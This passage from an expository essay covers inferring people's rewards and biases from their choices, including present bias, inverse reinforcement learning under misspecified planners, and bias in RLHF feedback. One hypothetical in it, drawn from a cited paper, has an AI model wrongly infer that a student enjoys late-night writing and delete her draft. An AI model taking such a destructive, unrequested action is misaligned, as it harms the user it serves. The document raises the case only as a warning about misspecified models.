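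Heidhues and Strack prove that an observer cannot infer β or δ from when people complete a task if the observer knows only that each day's costs and benefits are drawn independently from the same distribution. In their model, the chance that someone completes the task on a given day, if she hasn't already, never falls as the deadline approaches. For any pattern of chances with this property, and any β and δ, some distribution of costs and benefits produces exactly that pattern. This holds for both sophisticated and fully naive agents, although the proof for naive agents requires δ to be below 1.

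An observer can estimate β by assuming a shape for the payoff distribution, but the estimate may be badly wrong. Heidhues and Strack describe a perfectly consistent agent with five days to complete a task. The observer knows the exact chance of completion on each day, the true δ, and the mean and spread of the agent's payoffs. If the observer wrongly assumes one of four other standard distributions, the estimates of β range from 0.56 to 0.82. Some of these models fit so well that the observer would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

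It would help if the observer also knew how much the person would pay each day to keep the option of doing the task later. With that information and a known δ, 20 days of data could pin down β fairly well in this example, but five days would still be almost useless.

### What demand for commitment adds

Demand for commitment is a useful check on whether a preference reversal reflects temptation or new information. Someone who changes her mind because she has learned something should be glad she was free to do so, while someone who foresees that she will give in to temptation may want to remove the option. An exponential discounter with correct beliefs would never pay just to lose an option. The sophisticated agent in the gym example would pay up to 1 for a contract that forced her to exercise, because it would make the whole plan worth 1 at the start.

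In the fourth week of their experiment, Augenblick and colleagues let students choose whether their advance plans or their later revisions would be more likely to count. When the choice cost nothing, 59 percent favored their advance plans. When the second week arrived, these students had cut their planned work by an average of 3.6 tasks, compared with 0.9 for the other students. This link is better evidence of present bias than the reversals alone, because new information alone doesn't explain why the students who revised their plans more also tended to favor limiting their later revisions.

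However, only 9 percent of the students chose commitment when it cost 25 cents. This may be weaker evidence against present bias than it seems, because students may not have thought it worth 25 cents to avoid postponing 3.6 tasks, or about three minutes of work, for a week.

Lack of demand for commitment is weak evidence against present bias. A naive agent sees no reason to pay for a contract, however strong her present bias. A sophisticated agent may also refuse if she values flexibility. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that she will be ill on the day, which would make exercise 20 units more unpleasant. At the start, she gives the effort a weight of one-half, so this risk lowers the value of the contract by 0.1 × 20/2 = 1. The contract is now worth nothing to her, although her discounting hasn't changed. In the parking-fine model, even a sophisticated agent with a strong present bias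 never wants an earlier deadline, because every extra day gives her another chance to pay when doing so is only a small nuisance.

People may also accept commitments they don't need. In a field experiment on gym attendance, on which Taubinsky also worked, many people who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted a contract to go less often. It is hard to see why the same person would need both. Some may have misunderstood the offers or agreed to them without much thought.

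People who have a problem with self-control may not understand it well. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, offered a bank's low-income clients a savings account that let them choose their own savings plan and the penalty for breaking it. Although the accounts greatly increased average savings at the bank, 55 percent of clients broke their plans and lost money. They may have known they would be tempted to stop saving but underestimated how large a penalty they would need. Their choices reveal some awareness of the problem but not the true β.

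Strack and Taubinsky conclude that adding data on commitment to data on reversals can narrow the range of possible values for β, but doesn't generally reduce it to a single value.

### When someone really does change her mind

Suppose the woman always plans to exercise but wants to go home when she reaches the gym, and she would pay in advance for a contract that made her stay. If an observer has ruled out new information, changing tastes and all the other explanations, this is good evidence that the weights in her calculations change as the workout approaches. The observer can then reject exponential weights and predict which contracts she will accept.

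But a patient bad planner who had noticed her own mistakes would sign the same contract at the same price. She would know that, when it is time to go to the gym, she will underestimate the benefit to next year's health. The contract then helps her get what she wants throughout. If she instead cares more about the present, the contract lets her preferences at signing override her preferences when it is time to go.

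A preference reversal shows that a person wants different things at different times, but not which of those wishes is the mistake. Even if she formed the earlier wish calmly, it could be the mistaken one, because people can also make mistakes in planning ahead. For example, someone might plan a workout without remembering how exhausting the last one was.

Chatterjee and Garrett (2026), in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, give an example in which this matters for policy. Economists often model borrowers who repay late as naive and present-biased. Chatterjee and Garrett instead describe a borrower whose patience varies at random. He overestimates how often he will be patient, but he never disagrees with his earlier self about what to do when he is impatient. If he is certain that he will be patient in the future and never is, he has the same preferences and beliefs as the fully naive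 borrower in the usual model. But economists who use the usual model judge his welfare by the wishes of a patient long-run self, and conclude that he borrows too much and repays too late. Chatterjee and Garrett judge it by his actual impatience at each date, and conclude that loan contracts often make him wait too long to spend his money.

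## Does it help to assume a particular bias, or a bias shared by everyone?

An observer who doubts that people plan well can still assume something about how they go wrong. For example, she might assume that everyone discounts hyperbolically and is either naive or sophisticated, and then infer from a person's choices which type he is, how impatient he is and what he likes. This assumption excludes almost all of the planners that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows, but the answer may be wrong if the person plans in a way that the observer didn't consider.

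### Donuts on the way to the café

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman worked out an early version of this method in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). One of their examples is a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit. An observer who treats every departure from good planning as random will conclude that the person wants to smoke, because random errors wouldn't favor cigarettes day after day.

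The test case is a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice sets out on the shortest route to the café but stops for donuts at the second donut store, which is on the way. This is odd whatever her preferences, because the other donut store was closer to where she started. Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the second donut store.

A naive hyperbolic discounter could behave like Alice. Suppose donuts are worth 10 to her and k = 1. The nearer donut store is two steps away, and the café is five steps away, with the second donut store three steps along the route. At the start, the nearest donuts are worth 10/3 to her, so she heads for the café only if it is worth more than 20, because she divides its value by 6. At the door of the second store, donuts are worth 10 and the café is two steps away, so she gives in only if the café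 is worth less than 30. We can therefore infer from her path that she likes the café two to three times as much as donuts.

Evans and colleagues inferred the value of k, and whether Alice is naive, sophisticated or doesn't discount at all, instead of assuming either. They also inferred how good each restaurant is (on arrival and one step later), which restaurants she believes are open, and how noisy her choices are. They gave every value within a fixed range the same starting probability. A program then calculated how likely the observed path was under each combination of values and updated the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

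The program inferred that Alice either chooses very noisily or is naive. If she is naive, she likes the café more than donuts, but not too much more. Beth's path has several possible explanations. She may be a sophisticated agent avoiding temptation. But if the noodle shop is closed and she may not know it, she could have been heading there and settled for the café.

### Do people draw the same conclusions?

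Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judges. In the first experiment, 120 people saw two trips that suggested a preference for the café, and then saw either Alice's or Beth's path. They rated four explanations for the path, and the highest-rated were that Alice had given in to temptation and that Beth had avoided it.

In the second experiment, people saw no earlier trips and wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice and 40 for Beth. They now cited temptation less often than a false belief or a simple preference. Alice might not have known about the nearer donut store, or might have liked the second one better. The program also ranked temptation below both, because a naive or sophisticated agent takes such a path only if her tastes fall within a narrow range.

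In the third experiment, 50 people saw someone choose donuts twice and then the café once, by Beth's long route. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café, and 54 percent of the human judges picked the café as the person's preference. A version of the program that left out time inconsistency inferred that the person prefers donuts and could explain the café trip only as noise.

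Evans and colleagues count this as agreement, but the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the judges may have been evenly split. The first two experiments are better evidence that people explain choices by temptation and false beliefs, as the program does.

They are weaker evidence that these explanations are right. Evans and colleagues wanted a better standard than human opinion. Their program also defines what someone prefers as what she would choose without discounting, so it couldn't have found that Alice's impatience was one of her values. Adding a second version of Alice, who really cares less about later meals, wouldn't have helped the program distinguish the two, because both would have taken the same paths.

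### One planner for everyone

One natural way to learn more is to assume that many people share a planner and differ only in their reward functions. Each new person's behavior then provides evidence about how the same planner acts on a different reward function.

Assuming that everyone shares the same bias does exclude some explanations. The indifferent planner can't explain why two people act differently in the same situation, because it ignores their rewards. The greedy planner still can, since each person could have a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she does.

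Assuming a shared bias can also narrow down the discount function. The table describes three naive women who all calculate with k = 1. As before, a membership has a reward of −1 and the later benefit of exercise is 30, but the women dislike exercise to different degrees. The last two columns show what buying a membership and exercising is worth at the start.

| Reward for exercising | What she does | Worth to her if k = 1 is part of her values | Worth to her if her values count all times equally |
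|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | Buys and exercises | 3 | 17 |
| −16 | Buys and goes home | 1 | 13 |
| −20 | Goes straight home | −1 | 9 |

If the observer knew these rewards, the first woman's workouts would show only that k is below 1.5, and the second woman's departure from the gym would show only that it is above 0.875.

The observer usually doesn't know the rewards, so each new person adds an unknown as well as evidence. It helps to know something about how tastes vary. Suppose a health insurer picks people at random and raises their future benefit from exercise from 10 to 14. Because the choice is random, these people and the rest should dislike exercise equally on average. If the log-odds of exercising then average 2 higher in the group with the larger benefit, the shared weight on the next step is 2/4 = 0.5. Equal average dislike is easier to believe than the assumption in the blood pressure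 example, where one woman's workouts had to feel the same before and after the news.

But observing more people, however many, cannot show whether the three women in the table are impatient or plan badly. Everyone may have impatient values and plan well, or everyone may value all times equally and share a planner that mistakenly divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. Each woman would behave the same way under both accounts, but her values would differ. A helper who accepts the first account would leave the third woman at home, because exercising is worth −1 to her. A helper who accepts the second would get her to the gym, because she would gain 9 by exercising.

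Armstrong and Mindermann's sign reversal also still works, as long as the observer reverses everyone's rewards along with the shared planner.

When an observer compares people to tell impatience from planning errors, the answer depends on what the observer assumes they have in common. Suppose one woman acts as if the next step has a weight of 0.9 and another as if it has a weight of 0.5. If a shared planning error multiplies everyone's true weight by the same factor, and nobody values the next step more than the present, that factor must be at least 0.9. If the error also never exaggerates the future, the factor is at most 1, so the second woman's true weight is between 0.5 and about 0.56, and she is impatient. But the observer could equally assume that people share the same values and differ in how well they plan, in which case the second woman might be perfectly patient.

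### When a known bias makes inference easier

Once an observer has settled on a bias, people's tastes can be easier to infer if they have that bias. If the three women in the table valued all times equally and planned perfectly, they would all buy memberships and exercise, and the observer would learn only that none of them dislikes exercise by more than 29. Because they calculate with k = 1, they do three different things, and the observer learns more about their tastes.

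Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found this effect in simulations. They created 20 random environments with 64 possible reward functions each, and simulated agents with eight kinds of irrationality at various strengths, including hyperbolic discounting, short planning horizons, excessive optimism and noise. An observer who knew exactly how each agent was irrational then inferred its rewards. With enough data, the observer did better than with a perfectly rational agent for at least one strength of seven of the eight kinds. The exception was a distorted view of gains and losses.

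They also simulated a driver who wants to merge into traffic and has one of four possible reward functions. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, all four led to much the same driving, so the observer learned almost nothing about which one the driver had. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would go off the road to overtake if their preference for speed was strong enough. With three-step planning, the observer's average score was as good as if it had given the true reward function a probability of 50 percent, compared with 25 percent for a blind guess among the four.

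Chan and colleagues also prove that in some problems an irrational agent's behavior reveals everything about its rewards, while a rational agent's behavior reveals nothing about them. They suggest training people to act shortsightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot.

An observer that assumes the wrong bias can reach less accurate conclusions than if it had never observed the agent. This could happen when Chan and colleagues' observer treated irrational agents as rational but noisy. In the gym example, an observer who thinks the second woman is patient and plans well will infer from her going home that her dislike of exercise exceeds 30, when it is actually 16.

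An approximately correct model often did much better. In many cases, the observer needed to know only the kind of irrationality, not its strength. The observer could even confuse two kinds of shortsightedness, a low discount factor and a short planning horizon, and still do better than if it assumed noisy rationality.

Chan and colleagues used simulations for these results because scoring the observer's guesses about real people would have required knowing those people's true reward functions. They could have learned these only by assuming which biases people have. The simulations show how useful a correct model of human bias would be, but not which model is correct.

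### Small mistakes about discounting

A small error in the assumed bias causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Suppose the observer knows that the later benefit of exercise is 30 and that a woman's log-odds of exercising at the gym are −1. The only unknown is how much she dislikes exercise. If the observer assumes that she gives the next step a weight of w, her inferred dislike is 1 + 30w. This is 16 with the true weight of 0.5, 17.5 with 0.55, and 19 with 0.6. The error in the reward is proportional to the error in the weight.

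Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a general bound. Under certain conditions, the average squared error in the inferred reward is at most a fixed multiple of the difference between the assumed and the actual behavior. The main condition, log-concavity, roughly means that once raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes that action more attractive. They give a simple navigation problem that breaks this condition, and warn that anyone who relies on the result in such a case could get a catastrophically wrong answer without knowing it.

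They also give an upper limit on how much the behavior can differ when the assumed discount factor is wrong, but this limit can be too loose to be useful. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, a true discount factor of 0.9 and an assumed one of 0.95, the limit is 40 (measured as KL divergence). An observer who gave a probability of one half to something the person always does would be off by only 0.69 on the same scale. The limit guarantees that the difference disappears as the assumed discount factor approaches the true one, but it doesn't guarantee that the difference is small at 0.95.

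Experiments by Hong and colleagues are more encouraging. In simulations of shortsighted agents choosing between a nearby reward and a larger, more distant one, small errors in the assumed discount factor led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers then collected attempts by ten people at *Lunar Lander*, a game in which players tend to misjudge gravity and crash before they reach the landing pad. The observer had to infer where the pad was, and its estimate steadily improved as the assumed model came closer to how these people played.

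Hong and colleagues also show that in any problem with a continuous range of actions, and for any set of recorded choices, there could be a person who differs only very slightly from the assumed model but whose inferred rewards are badly wrong. They consider this case unlikely in practice because the person would have to be biased at exactly the recorded actions.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate reach a more pessimistic conclusion because they assume the observer knows much less about the rewards. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits the data best, and in their experiments only one number was unknown. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function. They prove that an observer who assumes the wrong discount factor has no guarantee of finding a reward function with the right optimal policies. An observer who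 assumes softmax choices, however, can be completely wrong about the amount of noise in those choices and still rank policies correctly.

That proof required exactly the right optimal policies, and they expected a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct results. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that this isn't guaranteed. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite ways. A distance of 0.5 means the rankings are roughly unrelated. If the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the observer can't be sure that the distance between the inferred and true reward functions is below 0.5.

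The reason is again that potential shaping can add a reward now and subtract a larger one later, like a loan. Suppose a woman with γ = 0.95 can choose A, which is worth 10 to her, or B, which gives her a reward of 15 now. An observer who thinks γ = 0.96 might conclude that A gives her 970 now and −1,000 at the next step, since 970 − 0.96 × 1,000 = 10. These rewards fit her behavior. But at her real discount factor, they make A worth 970 − 950 = 20, so a helper who used them would recommend A when she is better off with B.

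The observer in this example had to believe in a loan of 1,000 to get a choice between 10 and 15 wrong. If the observer knew that no later reward was larger than 20, the mistake about A could be at most 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid their result, as long as the true rewards satisfy the restriction. A sensible limit on rewards is therefore a good defense against a small error in the discount factor.

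This defense is weak in the dispute about the woman at the gym. The candidate weights for the next step are 0.5 and 1, so an ordinary later benefit of 30 adds either 15 or 30 to the value of a workout, a difference of 15.

### Which wrong models are harmless?

Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper also gives an exact condition for when a wrong model does no serious harm. For softmax models, the person must behave as the assumed model would if her rewards were slightly different. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on a similar condition. It shows that if a demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the goal of a task, the inferred rewards work about as well in new environments as the demonstrator would.

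At the gym door, the patient bad planner behaves like a good planner whose later benefit is 15 instead of 30. The difference matters because exercising is worth 14 to her under the true reward function and −1 under the other. A helper who learned the wrong one would choose going home every time, as she already does.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) assumes a different bias, limited attention, and estimates how it affects people's plans. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) warns that small errors in a fixed model of behavior can greatly change the conclusions drawn from it, and proposes learning from tasks whose rewards are already known.

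Even the right model may not predict what someone will do in new circumstances. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an AI system always picks the action it expects to be best, and that its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the setting where observers have watched it. In their example, the system chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure varies naturally, and observers want to know which it would choose for patients taking a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The system may believe that the first treatment would succeed for 20 percent of these patients and the second for 80 percent, or that the figures are 80 and 40 percent. Both sets of beliefs are consistent with everything the observers have seen, so the observers can't tell which treatment the system would choose.

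An observer can partly check an assumed bias by changing the environment. If the second donut store moved to a side street, a naive Alice would no longer pass it and would reach the café. An Alice who simply liked that branch best would go to its new address. Evans and colleagues' method could use the result of such a test, because its list of planners includes both possibilities. But the test wouldn't show whether a naive Alice cares less about later meals or misjudges how much she will enjoy them, since she would walk on to the café in either case.

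## Can the agent's biases be learned from data?

A graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline. An observer who assumes the student discounts hyperbolically might conclude the student enjoys long nights of writing. An AI assistant that believed this might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to show what can go wrong when an observer assumes the wrong bias. The student had underestimated how long the work would take. Shah and colleagues tried to learn from data how a person turns rewards into actions. They accepted that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem makes this impossible without assumptions, and looked for the weakest assumptions that might work.

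### Training a network to plan like a person

In their method, a neural network replaces the planner. It receives a map of a small environment and the reward at each location, and returns the probability of each move. The network is differentiable, which means a program can calculate how a small change in any of its settings, or in any reward, would change its predictions. The observer can therefore keep the rewards fixed and adjust the network until its predictions match the person's behavior, or keep the network fixed and adjust the rewards.

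The known-reward version does one and then the other:

1. The observer collects tasks in which they already know the person's rewards, and trains the network to predict what the person does in them.
2. The observer stops adjusting the network and, in each new task, looks for the rewards that would make it predict the person's behavior.

Knowing some of the rewards rules out the most troublesome planners. The perverse agent's planner minimizes total reward, so it predicts the wrong behavior once the observer knows which outcomes are good. The indifferent planner ignores rewards, so it can't explain why behavior changes with them. But a planner could fit every training task and still behave differently in the next one, so the observer must also assume that the person plans the same way in similar tasks and that this way of planning is fairly simple. Shah and colleagues call the assumption of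 a constant planner strong, because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

The near-rational version doesn't require any known rewards:

1. The observer simulates perfect planners with random rewards and trains the network to imitate them.
2. The observer infers the person's rewards as if the person were also a perfect planner.
3. The observer adjusts the network and the rewards together until they fit the person's behavior better.

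This version also assumes a constant planner, but instead of assuming the rewards are known, it assumes the person plans almost perfectly. A search that starts from perfect planning and moves in small steps is unlikely to end at the perverse agent's planner, which is as far from perfect as possible.

### How well it worked in simulated mazes

Shah and colleagues tested both versions on simulated people in random 14-by-14 mazes, each with seven squares that held rewards or penalties. One simulated person planned perfectly and five had a bias: a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated one, one who looked only a few steps ahead, one who overestimated the chance that their moves would work, and one who underestimated it. Each of the six also had a noisy version, which made twelve in all. The observer received 8,000 policies from each. In the known-reward version, it also received the rewards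 for 7,000 of those policies and had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same network to imitate either a perfect planner or one that follows the softmax rule, then used it to infer rewards without learning how the simulated person planned. The table shows how much reward a perfect planner would collect by relying on the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

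| Simulated person | Assume perfect planning | Assume softmax | Learn from known rewards | Learn from near-rational start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Sophisticated | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 87.9 |
| Naive, noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Sophisticated, noisy | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one. For hyperbolic discounters, though, most of the gain depended on knowing some of the rewards. The version that assumed a near-rational agent did about as well for these agents as the better of the two fixed assumptions.

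The network was also an imprecise planner. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planning program that assumed almost perfect planning, the score for the naive discounter without noise was 96.1, even though the assumption was false. They concluded that the loss from using a network was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias, and recommended a middle ground between learning everything from data and building in known human biases. This conclusion depends on the kind of person, however, since the exact program scored only about 48 with noisy discounters. They also cautioned that these were simple simulated problems without real people. The mazes may also have made high scores easy to get, since a helper who finds the best square can score well by going there and staying, whatever it believes about the others.

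In a further test, the researchers trained the planner and the rewards together without the near-rational start, and the average score fell to 2.6. Yet this version was the best at predicting the naive discounter's moves in new mazes with the same rewards and different walls. It got 71 percent of them right, compared with 62 percent for the near-rational version. Choosing a method by its predictions would therefore have favored the one whose rewards were almost worthless.

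### The labels decide who is patient

Shah and colleagues knew the true rewards because they had chosen them, and they counted discounting as a bias because they had programmed it into the planner. Real people's rewards are not known in this way, and Rohin Shah told the podcast AXRP (2020) that the known-reward version is good for intuition but "unrealistic in practice". The observer must also decide before training whether time preference is a bias or part of what the person values.

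Suppose the woman from the gym often chooses between a small reward now and a reward of 10 at the next step. Her log-odds of waiting are −1 when the immediate reward is 6 and 1 when it is 4, so she acts as if the later reward were worth 5. To train a network on these choices, an observer labels each option with its value to her. If the observer believes that she values all times equally, the later reward is labeled 10, and the network learns to halve the value of anything one step away, which the observer takes to be her mistake. If the observer believes that she really cares half as much about the next step, the later reward is labeled 5, and the network learns no systematic error.

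Both observers then watch her at the gym door. They know that exercising has an immediate reward of −16 and that her log-odds of exercising are −1, and they use their networks to infer what the later benefit is worth to her.

| | Labels assume patience | Labels assume impatience |
|---|---|---|
| Label for a reward of 10 at the next step | 10 | 5 |
| What the network learns | She halves later values by mistake | She plans well |
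| Inferred value of the later benefit | 30 | 15 |
| Value of exercising | 14 | −1 |

One observer would urge her to stay, and the other would let her go home. Both networks fit all the training tasks and predict the same behavior in every new task, so testing their accuracy could not show which labels were wrong. More tasks with the same kind of label would only make each observer more confident.

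If the observers agreed to label each reward by how good it is when it arrives, which is 10 for both of them, they would train identical networks that halve later rewards. They would still disagree about whether a helper should correct for the halving. The near-rational version has the same problem, because someone must decide whether the perfect planner at the start weights all times equally or uses the woman's own weights.

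Some tasks have values that nobody disputes. Suppose every point in a computer game is worth the same amount of money, which the player receives at the end. A player who grabs a few points early and misses many later ones as a result has made a mistake, however impatient she is. An observer could learn a planner from such tasks and apply it to choices that involve real delays. But a game, like the mirrors that Enke and colleagues used, can't show whether someone has trouble foreseeing what a reward will be like.

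*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* also starts from known rewards. Its simulated drivers receive a reward of 100 for reaching their goal, −10 for hitting a traffic cone and −100 for hitting a parked car. From 125 drives by each of 1,000 drivers, the researchers estimated how strongly each driver tended to overlook different objects. They could detect a tendency to ignore cones more easily than a tendency to ignore parked cars, because the danger of a crash gives drivers a strong reason to notice parked cars despite the bias. The most harmful biases may therefore be the hardest to estimate.

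### Learning how far ahead real people look

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used data from 52 people who crossed a simulated road and 47 who drove on a simulated highway. Their method learns a single reward function and several planners that look different distances ahead, then estimates which planners a person relies on in each situation. Each planner adds up rewards for a fixed number of steps and uses a rough estimate for everything after that, so the method does not model discounting.

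The method predicted 65 percent of the pedestrians' actions and 72 percent of the drivers', compared with 55 and 63 percent for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. But a network that imitated people without using rewards predicted 69 and 79 percent. Nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so the better predictions don't show that the method separated rewards from foresight correctly.

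Kim and colleagues therefore compared the inferred foresight with questionnaire responses. On the highway, people looked further ahead when they were close to another car, and this change was larger in more impulsive people. This is some evidence that the method measures a real trait. But the estimates of this change were only weakly reproducible when the researchers retrained the model.

### Biases in the data that train language models

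Developers of language models face a similar problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a program infers a reward for each response. The program usually assumes that everyone follows the softmax rule with the same amount of noise.

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) instead estimates each worker's reliability while inferring the rewards. Reliability ranges from 1 for a worker who follows the standard model, through 0 for one who answers at random, to −1 for one who tends to choose the worse item. Choices depend only on the product of a worker's reliability and the difference in reward, so doubling all the rewards and halving everyone's reliability fits the data equally well. The method removes this ambiguity by fixing the average and spread of the rewards. But if the average is set to zero, reversing the sign of every reward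 and every worker's reliability changes neither the product nor the average and spread. This is the same sign reversal that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and ruling it out requires a further assumption, such as that most workers are honest.

Asking people different questions can sometimes replace an assumption. Suppose 60 percent of answers favor response A over response B. This could mean that 60 percent of people always prefer A, or that everyone picks A 60 percent of the time. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't separate lasting disagreement from passing noise, but that asking the same people again can. In this example, everyone would repeat their answer in the first case, but only 52 percent would in the second. Letting people decline to choose also shows how many have no clear preference. Neither method detects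 a bias that makes someone give the same wrong answer every time.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tried to detect such biases with a second language model. This model estimates how likely each choice is to reflect a known bias, and training gives less weight to choices that are more likely to be biased. The researchers built comparisons in which the biased answer was preferred three times out of four. A model trained on these in the usual way gave the unbiased answer less than 2 percent of the time, while one trained with the adjusted weights did so 68 percent of the time.

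This is a large improvement, but it depends on how often the judge recognizes the bias. The share of unbiased answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognized more than 85 percent of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it recognized less than 55 percent of the time. Horter and colleagues also used the unbiased answers to tune the weights. Tuning makes sense for a mistake in probability, such as thinking that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

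Correcting stated preferences for bias is harder to justify when the supposed bias is impatience. Horter and colleagues mention hyperbolic discounting among the things that can distort these preferences. A judge that treated impatience as a distortion would give less weight to a preference for advice to enjoy the money now, while a judge that treated it as a value would count that preference in full. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism when a language model overrules what people say they want.

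*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) instead suggests collecting people's judgments over time, because feedback given during a conversation tends to reward responses that win immediate approval. Later judgments would help when someone has since learned that the advice she received was bad. But if she has learned nothing new and simply cares about different things at different times, a developer would still need to choose which judgment to train on.

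### A bias that watching cannot reveal

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether an AI system could detect a user's bias from the user's choices. In their model, the user repeatedly chooses between several options, each with a fixed probability of success, and gradually comes to favor those that seem to succeed most often. A biased user recognizes a success with probability u and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. The system observes the choices but not the outcomes.

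To this user, an option that really succeeds with probability μ seems to succeed with probability

uμ + v(1 − μ).

If u = 0.75 and v = 0.15, an option that succeeds 60 percent of the time seems to the biased user to succeed 51 percent of the time, and one that succeeds 20 percent of the time seems to succeed 27 percent of the time. An unbiased user would see the same rates in a world where the options really succeed 51 and 27 percent of the time. If the two users start with the same beliefs, they are equally likely to make each choice, and each choice is equally likely to seem successful to them. Their later beliefs and choices therefore have the same probabilities at every step.

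The bias can even reverse the order of the options. If u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, the option that succeeds most often seems to succeed least often, so the system can't determine whether the user's favorite is the best option or the worst. In simulations, programs trained on 10,000 histories of each kind of user identified the biased users only half the time, no better than guessing.

Observing the biased user for longer doesn't help either, because their later choices are as misleading as their earlier ones. By contrast, in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, a viewer who is still finding out which films she likes makes fewer mistakes as she learns, so her later choices are more informative.

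This result is narrower than Armstrong and Mindermann's in one respect. Here, a system could identify the bias if it saw the real outcomes, but their observer already knows what every action leads to and still cannot identify it.

### Intervening to expose a bias

Biechy and colleagues also study users with confirmation bias. The more such a user trusts an option, the more likely she is to mistake its failure for a success. She can get stuck with a bad option forever. In one simulation, biased users lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones over 1,000 choices.

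The system can expose this bias by making a trusted option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user loses confidence and switches, while a biased user sees most of the failures as successes and stays. In simulations where the system could force users to keep choosing the option, 16 failures were enough to identify the type of user with 95 percent accuracy. When users chose freely, it took 27 rounds, but an unbiased user experienced only about ten deliberate failures because she soon switched.

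The intervention doesn't solve the problem in the impossibility proof, because the proof concerns a fixed bias and the intervention relies on one that grows with trust. If someone with a fixed bias never mistakes a failure for a success (v = 0), forced failures can't distinguish them from an unbiased user, because both see the failures the same way. We don't yet know whether a system could detect confirmation bias just by watching. Biechy and colleagues add that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away, and that systems should never fabricate outcomes.

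A patient woman who always halves later rewards by mistake resembles the user with the fixed bias, because she reacts to any change in the rewards as an impatient woman would. An intervention that distinguishes the two women has to change how a woman plans without changing what she values.

Suppose an app could show her vividly how she will feel at the next step. If she is patient and undervalues the benefit of 30 only because she can't picture it, the app raises the benefit's weight from 0.5 to 1, and her log-odds of exercising rise from −1 to 14. If she really cares half as much about the next step, her log-odds stay at −1. The observer must assume that the app improves her foresight without making her care more about the future, which is another exclusion restriction. The observer could check whether her foresight improves by comparing how she expects to feel with how she says she feels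 afterwards. If her forecasts become accurate and she still goes home, poor foresight is probably not the reason. If she starts to exercise, she may have corrected a mistake, or the app may have changed her values.

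## What could justify treating impatience as a mistake?

An assistant that urges the woman at the gym door to stay treats her impatience as a mistake, while one that calls her a taxi treats it as part of what she wants. Her behavior fits both views, so each assistant must be relying on something other than her behavior to choose between them.

Armstrong and Mindermann call this missing ingredient a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about the reward function or the planner that nobody could deduce from observations. It lets an observer prefer one explanation of a policy to another that fits equally well. Enough of her choices could disprove the assumption that they follow a hyperbolic curve, but no choice could disprove the assumption that the curve is a flaw in her planning, so only the second assumption is normative.

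Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's complaint that moral writers pass from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. Here, behavior is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought". The comparison isn't perfect, since what a woman wants seems to be a fact about her and doesn't by itself imply that anyone should do anything. It works better for the word "mistake". Calling her departure a mistake means that, by her own standards, she should have stayed, and her behavior doesn't show what those standards are.

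Yet people often agree about each other's mistakes. If a man drinks bleach from a lemonade bottle, nobody concludes that he wanted bleach. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human observers too. People who agree about such cases must therefore share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that they didn't learn from observation. Their agreement doesn't show that these assumptions are true, because people who shared false ones would also agree. People also agree much less about whether impatience is a mistake than about whether drinking the bleach was.

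Three hypothetical cases help compare the possible assumptions. In each, exercising gives a woman a reward of −16 and an actual later benefit of 30. When she reaches the gym door, she values exercising at −1, so she goes home.

- The present-biased woman is a quasi-hyperbolic discounter with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. The day before, she gives the effort and the benefit the same weight, so she wants to exercise.
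- The steadily impatient woman discounts exponentially with γ = 0.5. She doesn't want to exercise the day before either.
- The misinformed woman values all times equally but expects a benefit of only 15, so she never wants to exercise.

### Counting only the long-run weights

Economists often judge the welfare of quasi-hyperbolic discounters by the long-run criterion, which keeps δ and sets β to 1. By this standard, the present-biased woman loses 14 when she goes home.

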